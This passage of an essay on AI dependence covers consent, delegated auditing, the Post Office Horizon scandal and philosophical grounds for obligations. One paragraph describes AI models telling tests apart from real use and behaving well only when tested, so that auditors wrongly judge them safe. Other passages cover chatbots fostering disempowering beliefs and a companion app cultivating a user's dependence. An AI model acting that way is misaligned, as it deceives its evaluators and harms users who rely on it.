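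Anthropic has a further standard for people who depend on AI for information and advice. It compares this to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which can be reasonable even if people cannot easily check what they learn, provided the source is reliable and their trust depends on whether it is. This standard is more useful for the claimant, because her approval of the benefits system does not show how accurately it reads her payslips.

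### What users liked in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment.

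One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each outcome. The researchers compared a sample of these ratings with human judgements, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test, because the scale has only four levels.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one of these outcomes in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

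These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

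To find out what users thought of such exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that treated these ratings as proof of endorsement would have counted some of the riskiest conversations as successes.

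Ratings fell below average in conversations with signs that people had actually made judgements or taken actions that were not true to their values. The researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of how they chose the cases. They also compared different conversations rather than asking the same people again later. The ratings therefore don't establish that people approved at first and changed their minds on reflection.

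People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. In the cases the researchers describe, most went on believing rather than expressing regret, and some had ended relationships or lost money. Their approval, even after these consequences, was poor evidence of what they would think if they knew the facts.

None of this shows that people would reject most of their reliance on Claude. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The ratings also concern distorted beliefs and delegated decisions more than dependence. Sharma and colleagues counted reliance separately and found severe cases, such as people who said they couldn't get through the day without Claude, in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. They estimate that about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved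 people whose human support had collapsed. Those people may have no substitute for Claude, though a single transcript isn't enough to establish that.

Approval in the moment can also affect how companies train AI systems, because they often use models that predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. This did little to change how common disempowering replies were. A company that wants people to endorse their reliance after reflecting on it therefore probably needs to train for that directly.

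### When dependence changes the judgement

Dependence on an AI system can affect the reflection that is supposed to correct for hasty approval. Someone who gets most of her information from the system may never come across a reason to doubt it, and someone who has not written a difficult letter by herself for years may no longer know whether she could.

People also get used to power they cannot escape. Hume described how subjects first obey a new ruling family out of fear and necessity, then gradually come to see it as lawful. They eventually consent willingly, but only because they think the family's long rule has already given it a right to govern, so their consent cannot be the source of that right. If claimants approve of the benefits system after ten years because they assume it is the only way to run an office, their approval has the same weakness.

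However, a change of mind doesn't always mean that someone's judgement has been distorted. A claimant who distrusted the system may come to like it because it pays her in two days rather than four weeks. A reviewer can ask whether she would still approve of the system if she understood how she came to approve of it. Reminding her that caseworkers used to correct mistakes over the phone may change her mind if she likes the system partly because she has forgotten this, but it probably won't if she likes being paid quickly.

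Letting people compare would be better still. The county could give a random group of claimants a caseworker for three months and then let each of them choose how to claim. Choosing to go back to the AI system would be much stronger evidence of endorsement than years of logging on. But the county can run this trial only while it still has enough caseworkers to decide the group's claims.

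## Relying on others to evaluate the system

A claimant who tries both a caseworker and the AI system can tell which one paid her sooner, but not how often the system wrongly returns other people's claims or whether last month's model change made it worse. For that she needs delegated evaluation, in which experts or institutions make an assessment on behalf of people who cannot make it themselves. The county's best remaining argument may be that claimants don't need to understand the system as long as a good auditor does.

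### When it is rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) starts with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He doesn't have time to check them all, and some he lacks the ability to check. He struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, so he doubts he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

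Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it oneself. A person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Suppose an auditor checks a thousand rejected claims and finds that the system rejected few of them wrongly. A claimant hasn't seen the files, but if she has good reason to think the auditor checked them properly, it is rational for her to accept the result.

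Her reasons are about the auditor, though, and add nothing to the evidence about the system. Hardwig therefore insists that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If the county relies on a certificate that the provider issued after testing last year's model, nobody in the chain has evidence about the system claimants now use.

If people could rationally believe only what they had checked, rather than deferring to others, then the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. Scientists could not work under that rule. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Many contributors to such papers don't know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number.

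He concludes that a lay person should usually defer to experts even when her objection still seems good to her. That goes too far if the objection concerns something she knows better than they do. A claimant can point out that her second employer pays fortnightly without disputing the auditor's statistics, and an auditor who ignores her may misread the same payslip that the system did.

Hardwig also allows lay people to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, acts in bad faith or covers for colleagues. Other experts can set such suspicions aside and test the argument itself, but lay people have little else to judge by. This exception matters for AI because the company that sells a system has often done much of the testing.

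### Choosing between experts

Suppose the provider's engineer tells a public meeting that the system wrongly returns 2 claims in 100, and an adviser from a tenants' charity says the figure is 8. The claimant could ask other experts which of the two to believe, but Hardwig points out that this only extends her reliance on experts.

Alvin Goldman is more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he lists five kinds of evidence that a lay person might use: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, how third parties rate the experts (including through formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and the experts' past records.

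The claimant probably can't judge the statistics behind either figure. But if the adviser objects that the engineer's sample left out people with several jobs, and the engineer never answers, the claimant has some reason to favour the adviser. Goldman thinks consistently answering objections can be a sign of greater expertise. Speaking smoothly is a much weaker sign, because a company can hire people who are good at it.

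Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough that a lay person should ask who funded a study.

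Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Only an expert can predict today that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people can compare an auditor's forecast of the system's error rate with the results of appeals a year later. This works badly for rare disasters, because someone who always predicts that there won't be a disaster has a perfect record until one happens.

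A sceptic can reply that using these tests well takes expertise. The claimant might not know which credentials matter, or whether the engineer was silent because he had no answer or because the objection was too silly to need one. That seems right for close disputes, though the tests can still expose an auditor who has never examined a benefits system or who owns shares in the provider. The difficulty is also a good reason for the county to make these checks part of how it appoints auditors, instead of leaving 40,000 people to make them separately.

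An AI system's popularity is no substitute for evaluating it. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is whether someone deserves that trust. She cites a British poll in which 90% of people said they trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures don't show whether a particular doctor should be believed. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents left their children at greater risk because they distrusted the measles vaccine.

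Evidence of trustworthiness is hard to get, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. O'Neill argues that audits are worth having only if they reveal who deserves trust. Audits can also give people a reason to behave well, but many fail to do one or both. Schools judged by exam results may teach to the exam, and ordinary readers may be unable to use what an auditor publishes. One of her examples is a patient who signs a consent form she cannot understand. The form protects the doctor from liability but gives the patient no better basis for trusting him.

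### What an evaluator has to show

These arguments suggest what a reviewer should demand before telling lay people that they can rely on an evaluation.

The first requirement for an evaluator is competence at the specific task. An auditor of the benefits system needs to know the benefit rules as well as the software, and should be able to point to earlier findings that turned out to be right.

She also needs access to the system that people are using, since otherwise nobody at the end of Hardwig's chain has the evidence. For the benefits system, she needs to choose her own sample of claims, see the original payslips and test each new model before claimants have to use it. If the provider picked the files, it could show her only the cases it wanted her to see.

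An evaluator is independent if neither the provider nor the deployer can reward her for passing the system or punish her for failing it. If the provider pays her and can hire someone more lenient next year, a claimant has the reason Hardwig described for doubting her.

When an evaluator publishes her methods, other experts can find her mistakes and claimants' advisers can see what she didn't test. Most claimants will never read the methods, so they need a short statement they can use, such as "we checked 3,000 claims, and people with several jobs had 15 times as many wrongly returned as everyone else".

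Finally, someone, though not necessarily the auditor, must have the power to act on a bad result. If the auditor finds a serious fault and the office can carry on as before, her accuracy doesn't help the people whose claims the office returns.

An evaluator who is excellent in four of these respects can still be useless if they fail in the fifth. For example, even a highly skilled auditor can't find errors in files she isn't allowed to open.

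### Why a second auditor may add nothing

Consider an invented example. Of 1,000 AI systems, 200 are unsafe, so a system picked at random is unsafe with probability 20%. An audit passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. That means 760 of the 800 safe systems pass, and so do 60 of the 200 unsafe ones. The probability that a system is unsafe after it passes is therefore:

P(unsafe | pass) = 60 / (60 + 760) ≈ 7.3%

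Suppose a second, equally accurate auditor examines the systems that passed. If her errors are independent of the first auditor's, she passes 30% of the unsafe systems and 95% of the safe ones, which leaves 18 unsafe systems among the 740 that passed both audits. But if she makes exactly the same errors, she passes all 820 again.

| Audits passed | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
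| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| One | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 722 | 18 | 2.4% |
| Two, with the same errors | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |

A hundred auditors who all made the same errors would also leave the risk at 7.3%. Goldman proves the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Another expert's agreement is further evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. An auditor who passed a random nine in ten of the systems that the first one passed would fail this test without being a perfect copy, and the risk would still be 7.3%.

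Most real auditors fall in between. Suppose the second auditor writes her own tests but uses the sample of claims that the provider gave the first auditor. Of the systems that the first auditor passed, she might pass 80% of the unsafe ones and 98% of the safe ones, so her pass would lower the risk only to about 6.1%. The county would do far better to hire one auditor who passed only 10% of unsafe systems, because her pass alone would lower the risk to about 2.6%.

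Independent audits fail some safe systems. In the example, one audit fails 40 and two fail 78 between them, and people who would have benefited from those systems have to wait. The risk that remains after a system passes also depends on how many systems were unsafe to begin with. If half were unsafe, a system that passed one audit would still have a 24% chance of being unsafe, so an auditor's certificate means little to someone who doesn't know how common unsafe systems are.

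A county that wants a second opinion should therefore ask what could have misled the first auditor and find another who wouldn't be misled by the same thing. If the provider pays both auditors, for instance, the county could pay for one itself. A third auditor should start with people who have several jobs if the first two left them out.

### Outside evaluation of AI at the end of 2026

An auditor of the benefits system mainly needs claims, decisions and the benefit rules, which the county can give her. Evaluators of a general AI model are in a weaker position because the company that built it usually decides what they see. With ordinary access, they can send the model requests and read its answers. To learn more, they may need a version of the model without safeguards, records of how the model worked through a task, or staff who will explain how the company trained it.

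Even evaluators with good access run out of suitable tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models had reached that limit by then. A time horizon measures what a model can do, not how safe it is, but a reviewer cannot find the most a model could do if the test's tasks are too short.

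Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tests run before a model's release do not reliably predict how it will perform afterwards, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If an unsafe model behaves well whenever it detects a test, every auditor who uses recognisable tests can wrongly judge it safe. Their errors then coincide, as in the last row of the table, so hiring more of them gives little extra protection.

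Laws can improve access. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and to request access that can include source code. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. As written, the law meets the conditions of access and power to act better than most voluntary arrangements do. But the Commission still needs people competent to use that access, and inspecting source code is not enough to predict what a model will do.

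A law that requires audits may achieve less than it appears to. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so the missing reports do not prove that the others broke it. The law also sets no pass mark, so job applicants have to work out for themselves what a poor result means for them.

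AI companies have voluntarily promised access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company could see problems that someone testing only the finished product would miss.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff might also find it harder to stay independent of them. A reviewer should ask who pays the evaluators, whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes, and whether anyone has to delay a release because of it. A promise that leaves these points to the company mainly improves access, and the company could withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient, as happened to the investigators of a much simpler system.

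### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software and did not learn from data. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The sub-postmasters who ran branches under contract had to use it, and the Post Office held them personally liable when it showed a shortfall.

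Sub-postmasters could recount the money in their tills, but they couldn't inspect the software to see whether its total was wrong. Many later said the Post Office had told them nobody else was having such problems. Some covered the shortfalls with their savings. Others faced prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting, and the Post Office brought many of these cases itself.

The courts made it harder to question the system. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present rule to a 1999 act, passed the year Horizon arrived. Until then, prosecutors had to show that a computer was reliable before they could use its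 records.

Defendants may rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence about Horizon that defendants needed. The law therefore left defendants to find faults in a system they had little means of examining. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer gave the evidence that Horizon was sound. He knew the system well, but he worked for the company that supplied it. The court sent Misra to prison while she was pregnant.

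The presumption has a reasonable purpose. Trials would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every till and breathalyser worked, and most of these devices do work. According to the expert witnesses' organisation EWI, the Ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* goes further and argues that the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. A court that presumes a system was working should at least make sure the defendant can obtain the system's fault records.

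The BBC reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000. The cases relied on figures from the same software, so they were no more independent than auditors who make identical errors. An outsider might still have seen each conviction as further proof that sub-postmasters were stealing.

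In May 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters with similar problems. Their complaints were stronger evidence than they might seem next to hundreds of convictions, because people in separate branches were unlikely to have copied one another's shortfalls. Nobody who could have stopped the prosecutions gave the complaints that weight.

The Post Office later brought in a firm of forensic investigators, Second Sight. It sacked the firm in 2015 and closed the mediation scheme for sub-postmasters, then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Second Sight was a competent outside firm, but it depended on the Post Office for access and could not make the Post Office act on its findings.

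The sub-postmasters won in 2019, when the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause the kind of shortfalls they had described. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In 2024, 15 years after the seven stories appeared, Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, began in September 2020 and gained the power to compel witnesses the following June. In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, he called the ordeal "disastrous" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). The Independent reports that at least 59 people contemplated suicide and that Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also concluded that Post Office bosses had maintained that the system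 was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised and said it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers the harm to people and their compensation. In November 2026 the inquiry was still giving people whom Williams criticises a chance to respond before it published the rest. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for the final report before they recommend charges.

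Redress has been slow as well. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that by 30 September 2026 about £1,731 million had been paid to more than 14,000 claimants, and 87% of the claims received had been settled. The scheme for people with convictions will stay open until 31 July 2027. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), Williams recommended that the government explain "full and fair" redress as roughly what a civil court would award. Some people who accepted a fixed sum of £75,000 think it was too low, and Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that an independent assessor will consider their cases. The government has also ordered an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon.

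Engineers could have traced Horizon's faults with ordinary methods. Sub-postmasters suffered because the people with access to the evidence had reasons to defend the system, and those without access could not make them investigate. Better ways of explaining AI would not fix that. If the benefits system wrongly recorded that the claimant had a hidden income, and an appeals officer presumed that the record was right, she would be in much the same position as a sub-postmaster with a false shortfall. With an AI system, even an honest provider who disclosed every record might be unable to tell her why the error happened.

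### What people authorise when they trust an evaluator

A claimant can accept an auditor's finding that the system wrongly returns 2 claims in 100 and still think that 2 is too many. Hardwig limits his argument to matters on which there is evidence, so it supports deferring to the auditor about the error rate, but not about how many errors people should put up with or whether they should have to deal with a machine.

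People can choose to give an evaluator that authority. Suppose a tenants' association offers its members an AI adviser and tells them it will keep using the adviser only while it passes audits by someone they elected. Members can get the same advice from a volunteer if they prefer. Someone who signs up knowing all this has authorised the association to use any version that passes the audits, so her consent can still apply after a change of model that she knows nothing about.

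When a person consents to an AI system by relying on an elected auditor, her consent covers only the kinds of harm the auditor agreed to test for, and it ends if the testing stops. Her consent is also worth little if nobody can limit the harm the system might do, because electing an auditor does not limit that harm.

The county's claimants differ from the association because the county chose their auditor, and they must use the system whether or not they trust her. They can reasonably rely on what she tells them if she is competent and independent, has full access, publishes her methods, and someone has to act on the faults she finds. That gives the county a much better case for running the system than a ticked consent box does, but the claimants have still authorised neither the auditor nor the system. The audit may help to show that the office took care, but a claimant whose payslip the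 system misreads keeps her full complaint, just as she would if she had been outvoted.

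## Deciding whether dependence nobody chose creates obligations

Even if a good auditor checks the system, nobody has promised the claimant that it will keep working. The law probably requires the county to pay her housing support, but the provider's only contract is with the county. Whether either owes her more just because she would be in trouble without the system depends on where obligations to particular people come from.

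Scheffler's *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) distinguishes general duties, which people owe to everyone, from special duties, which they owe to particular people because of a relationship or past dealings. Voluntarists hold that people have special duties only if they have voluntarily taken them on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* stresses that voluntarism concerns only special duties. A voluntarist can still condemn a provider that lies to claimants or leaves their bank details where thieves can find them, because it should not do that to anyone. But voluntarists deny that the provider must keep serving a claimant, or spend money protecting her from a bad update, merely because she depends on it.

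Voluntarists disagree about how people take on an obligation. Some accept only explicit promises and contracts. Others include tacit agreement, or commitments that build up over time, as when two people become close friends without promising anything. Commitments of this last kind could include those of a provider that has spent years encouraging a hospital to rely on it. They don't easily include family duties. As Scheffler points out, children don't choose their parents or siblings and cannot simply end those relationships, but most people think they have duties to these relatives anyway.

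### Goodin's argument from cases

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argues that voluntarists have the explanation backwards. He starts with duties that nearly everyone accepts and asks what they have in common.

An infant cannot feed herself, so somebody has to feed her. *Parental Responsibility*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes Goodin's view that society assigns the care of a child, usually to the biological parents, but that the duty exists because the child is so vulnerable, whoever is chosen. A promise is hard to find here, since parents rarely choose their particular child.

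Goodin also discusses a case, described in *The Stranger Ethic*, in which a badly injured man tells the only passer-by to call an ambulance. The passer-by has to call whether or not he agrees to. A voluntarist can answer that this is only the general duty to rescue people. But the duty falls on this passer-by because nobody else is there, and he could walk on if a nurse had already called. Goodin adds that hospitality to travellers mattered more in ancient times, when a traveller without a host might have nowhere safe to sleep. As inns spread, travellers needed strangers less and the duty to host them weakened, as one would expect if it came from their vulnerability.

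A professional's clients are the closest case to users of an AI system. *Professional Responsibilities* lists three features of professional work that Goodin thinks a contract explains badly. The terms are mostly standard, so the client has little chance to negotiate them. Professionals can choose their clients, except that they must respond in an emergency. And a therapist who wants to stop treating a patient must give the patient notice and time to find someone else. The patient's vulnerability explains why the profession has these rules. A voluntarist can say that therapists accepted them when they joined the profession, but that explains only why the rules bind therapists.

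Goodin draws the vulnerability principle from such cases. It holds that people have special responsibilities to protect others whose interests are especially vulnerable to their actions and choices. *The Vulnerability Principle* explains that, on his account, a person is always vulnerable to someone in particular, with respect to a particular kind of harm. The claimant is vulnerable to the provider if a new model misreads her payslip, and to her landlord if the rent is late. A reviewer who has established who depends on whom, and for what, therefore has most of the information needed to apply the principle.

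Goodin's rule for assigning responsibility follows from this definition. The more a party's choices can affect a person's interests, the stronger that party's responsibility to protect them. If several parties could protect the person only by acting together, Goodin holds that they must organise themselves to do it. When an update goes wrong, the provider can restore the previous model and the office can make provisional payments, so each has a duty to do what it can, even if the other could also help.

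Goodin wants more than good behaviour from the stronger party. According to *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012), he thinks exploitation is a particular danger when one party has discretion over something the other needs and cannot get elsewhere. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), he argues that a welfare state can provide a morally acceptable form of dependence, unlike more individual forms of help. A person with a legal right to a payment doesn't have to please a donor. But if an engineer at the provider can decide how blurred a payslip may be, the engineer has some of the discretion that the legal right was supposed to remove.

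### Objections to the vulnerability principle

The principle seems to let people impose duties on others by making themselves dependent. Suppose a translator does all her work with a free chatbot, although the provider calls it experimental and warns that it may close at any time. She lets her other software lapse and stops keeping her own glossaries. When the provider announces that the chatbot will close, she says the provider must keep it open because she would otherwise lose her largest client.

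Goodin holds that how a vulnerability arose is irrelevant to who is responsible for dealing with it. Hospital care gives this view some support, since a hospital treats a drunk driver's injuries even though he caused them. Goodin can also say that the translator's interests are vulnerable above all to her own choices, so she had the main responsibility while she could still keep a backup. He presents the principle as "first and foremost an argument for aiding those in dire need", and most people who lose a client are not in dire need.

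History still seems to affect what is fair. Rogers and colleagues cite the philosopher Eva Kittay's objection that how someone came to be vulnerable to us can affect whether we should bear the responsibility. If a man kidnaps a nurse and then falls ill with nobody else around to look after him, she may have to call a doctor once she is free, but she doesn't owe him the devotion she owes her patients. Vulnerability can therefore create a minimal obligation however it arose, such as preventing grave harm when the burden is small, but any further obligation depends on how it arose. The chatbot's provider should give the translator some notice and let her download her work, but it doesn't have to keep the chatbot running for her.

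Another objection is that the person best able to help often already has a duty to do so. A lifeguard can reach a drowning swimmer first because the beach hired her to sit there, so her duty seems to come from her job. Goodin concedes part of this in his remark about society choosing who looks after a child. But the remark also contains his reply, because the swimmers' vulnerability is the reason the beach should hire a lifeguard at all. If she is asleep, the nearest strong swimmer has to go in, even though nobody hired him.

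That reply works less well when the assignment was unfair. Only two caseworkers at the benefits office can correct a claim by hand, because the county let their colleagues go. Taken simply, Goodin's principle gives each of them an enormous responsibility as a result. A defender of Goodin would say that the county has more power over the claimants' interests, since it could hire more caseworkers. That is right, but a reviewer reaches this answer only by asking who could change the arrangement as well as who can help today. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* suggests that one principle may explain what people owe while others explain who has to provide it. Goodin's principle is more convincing as one ground of obligation among several than as the source of all obligations.

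Scheffler presents the voluntarist objection as a complaint on behalf of the people who would bear the burden. Relationships take time and money, and the objection is that nobody should have to give either against their will. Suppose a programmer writes a free AI scheduling tool for her gardening club, and a hospital she has never heard of builds its staff rota on it. If the patients' vulnerability obliges her to maintain the tool, strangers can make her spend her evenings on it just by relying on it.

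Scheffler takes the objection to unchosen obligations seriously because it rests on values of freedom and autonomy that most people share. He also thinks that ordinary morality recognises some claims that nobody chose. People are born to parents and into a society they did not choose, and can never "wipe the slate clean". He leaves the dispute unresolved and regards it as a deep conflict among things that people value.

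The conflict is less serious for an AI company. The objection protects people's control over their own lives, and a company has no personal life to protect. It chose to enter the market, and it can limit how many customers it takes or charge more to guarantee continued service. The programmer probably owes the hospital a warning before she takes the tool down, and perhaps permission for someone else to maintain it. A company with ten million users can't use her objection to justify doing as little.

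Scheffler also describes a "distributive objection" on behalf of outsiders. If members of a group owe each other more, they give outsiders lower priority, even when the outsiders need help more. For example, a provider might assign its engineers to keep an old model running for rich firms that depend on it, rather than to fix an error that costs poor claimants their rent. This objection applies less to Goodin's principle than to a duty of loyalty to customers, because Goodin's principle gives most weight to the people whose interests the provider can affect most.

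### What a contract can settle

The provider may answer that it owes only what its contract promises, and that can be a good answer. Suppose a firm buys AI bookkeeping under a contract that either side may end with 30 days' notice. A rival offered a three-year guarantee at twice the price, but the firm preferred to save the money. If the provider then had to keep the service going because the firm had made no plans, the firm would get a guarantee it had declined to buy, and other customers would probably pay for it through higher prices.

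The contractual view seems right here because the firm could compare offers, understood the clause, and would bear most of the loss itself. A firm's weak planning should not make a cheap contract expensive.

The contractual view is harder to defend to people who had nothing to bargain with. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* acknowledges that theories basing justice on mutually beneficial cooperation cannot guarantee protection for vulnerable people, so defenders of these theories have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. A firm that turned down the safer offer could accept that argument, but the claimant never received an offer.

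The claimant is not a party to the contract between the county and the provider. They can agree which of them will pay when the system fails, but they cannot waive her claims. Goodin holds that responsibilities to a vulnerable party "both precede and constrain any bargain". It would be wrong for the provider to cut off 40,000 claimants overnight, even if a clause in the contract allowed it and protected the provider from being sued by the county.

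### How the dependence came about

Suppose the neighbouring county could lend the benefits office ten caseworkers. On Goodin's principle, the county's ability to help gives it some responsibility for the claimants. Most people would say the office has much more, even if both could help equally well, because the office closed the counter. This difference comes from the office's responsibility for having created the dependence, which Goodin's principle leaves out. A voluntarist can accept this responsibility too, since the office chose to close the counter and people generally have to repair harm they have wrongfully caused.

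Philosophers of parenthood have worked out what such a responsibility involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Archard's view that people who cause a child to exist must make sure someone cares for it, though they may arrange an adoption instead of raising it themselves. Similarly, the office must make sure claimants can get a decision, but it could pay another county to provide the caseworkers.

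It is hard to say how large a part someone must play in creating dependence before they have obligations to the people who depend on the system. A landlord who rents a flat to a couple may make it easier for them to start a family, but he isn't responsible for the child. The company that rents servers to the AI provider is in a similar position. A sensible test is whether someone removed people's alternatives, or decided that others should, and could have foreseen the result.

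A company can also owe people something because it invited them to rely on it. Suppose an AI tutoring company tells schools to plan the year around its product, then closes in March. It never promised to stay open until the exams. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises are only one way to become responsible for someone's expectations. In his view, a person who intentionally or negligently leads others to expect something, and has good reason to think they will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. The company could do this by warning the schools early, staying open until the exams or paying for another tutor.

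Scanlon's account explains why a company that had told schools it might close at any time would owe them less, even if its closure left the pupils equally stranded. It also explains why reliance alone does not create an obligation. According to a well-known story, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his afternoon walk. Because he had not invited them to do so, he would not have wronged them by staying at home.

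### Dependence as a normal condition, and power as a wrong

Invited reliance gives little support to a claim by someone who has never heard of the provider and expects nothing from it. Kittay offers a ground that doesn't require any dealings between the two. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she argues that dependence is a normal part of human life. Everyone starts out helpless, and many people become dependent again through illness or old age. Their carers have less time to earn a living, so the carers come to depend on others too. Kittay concludes that society owes support to both carers and the people in their care.

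This explains how the county can owe something to people other than the claimant, an obligation that is easy to miss if one considers only her and the companies with power over her. If her sister spends two evenings a month photographing payslips and arguing over the phone, the county has moved some of its work onto the sister, who therefore has a complaint even though she receives no benefits herself.

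Fineman (2021) argues in *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility* that because everyone depends on institutions throughout life, the state is responsible for ensuring that those institutions operate justly, whether or not anyone consented to them. She rejects the label "vulnerable populations" because it treats some people's dependence as exceptional.

But if everyone is vulnerable, an official cannot use vulnerability alone to decide whom to help first. Rogers and colleagues therefore distinguish vulnerability that comes with being human from vulnerability that depends on someone's situation. They call some vulnerability "pathogenic", including the kind that arises when a policy meant to help people makes them more vulnerable. An example would be a benefits system that shortens the queue but leaves claimants with nowhere else to apply.

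Rogers and colleagues also worry that a duty to protect people can be used to justify managing them. They think help should restore people's ability to act for themselves wherever possible. An office that corrects the claimant's form without telling her may protect her rent, but showing her the correction also lets her check it for mistakes.

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still dominated, and so unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Suppose an AI provider reads every payslip correctly and always gives the county six months' notice of a change. Someone who cares only about protecting claimants' interests has little to criticise, since those interests are safe for now. Pettit would still object if the provider could abandon this policy tomorrow without answering to anyone. To meet his objection, the claimants, or somebody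 accountable to them, would need the power to challenge the provider's decisions and have them reversed.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer answer that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They think a master's power makes little difference to what the other person can do if he will almost certainly never interfere. They also point out that a large enough group could always gang up on anyone, so if the mere possibility of interference counted as domination, everyone would be dominated all the time.

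Pettit has a good reply when people change their behaviour because of the power itself. A claimant who fears that complaints will slow her next payment may keep quiet about an error, and this harms her even if the office would never punish her. The argument is weaker where a court could already stop the provider within days. It also doesn't establish who should pay when a well-controlled system fails by accident, so a reviewer needs the other grounds to decide that.

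### Four dependences compared

These four hypothetical people depend on AI in different ways. A lonely man has stopped seeing his friends after two years of using a companion app that keeps telling him it missed him. A claimant has to use a benefits system that relies on AI. A caseworker can meet her quota only with AI summaries, though nobody decided that the office should need them. A translator built her business on an experimental chatbot against the provider's warnings.

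| Dependence | Vulnerability | Having created it | Invited reliance | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider cultivates it (the lonely man) | Yes, for the provider | Yes, for the provider | Yes, for the provider | Yes, if it can change the app at will |
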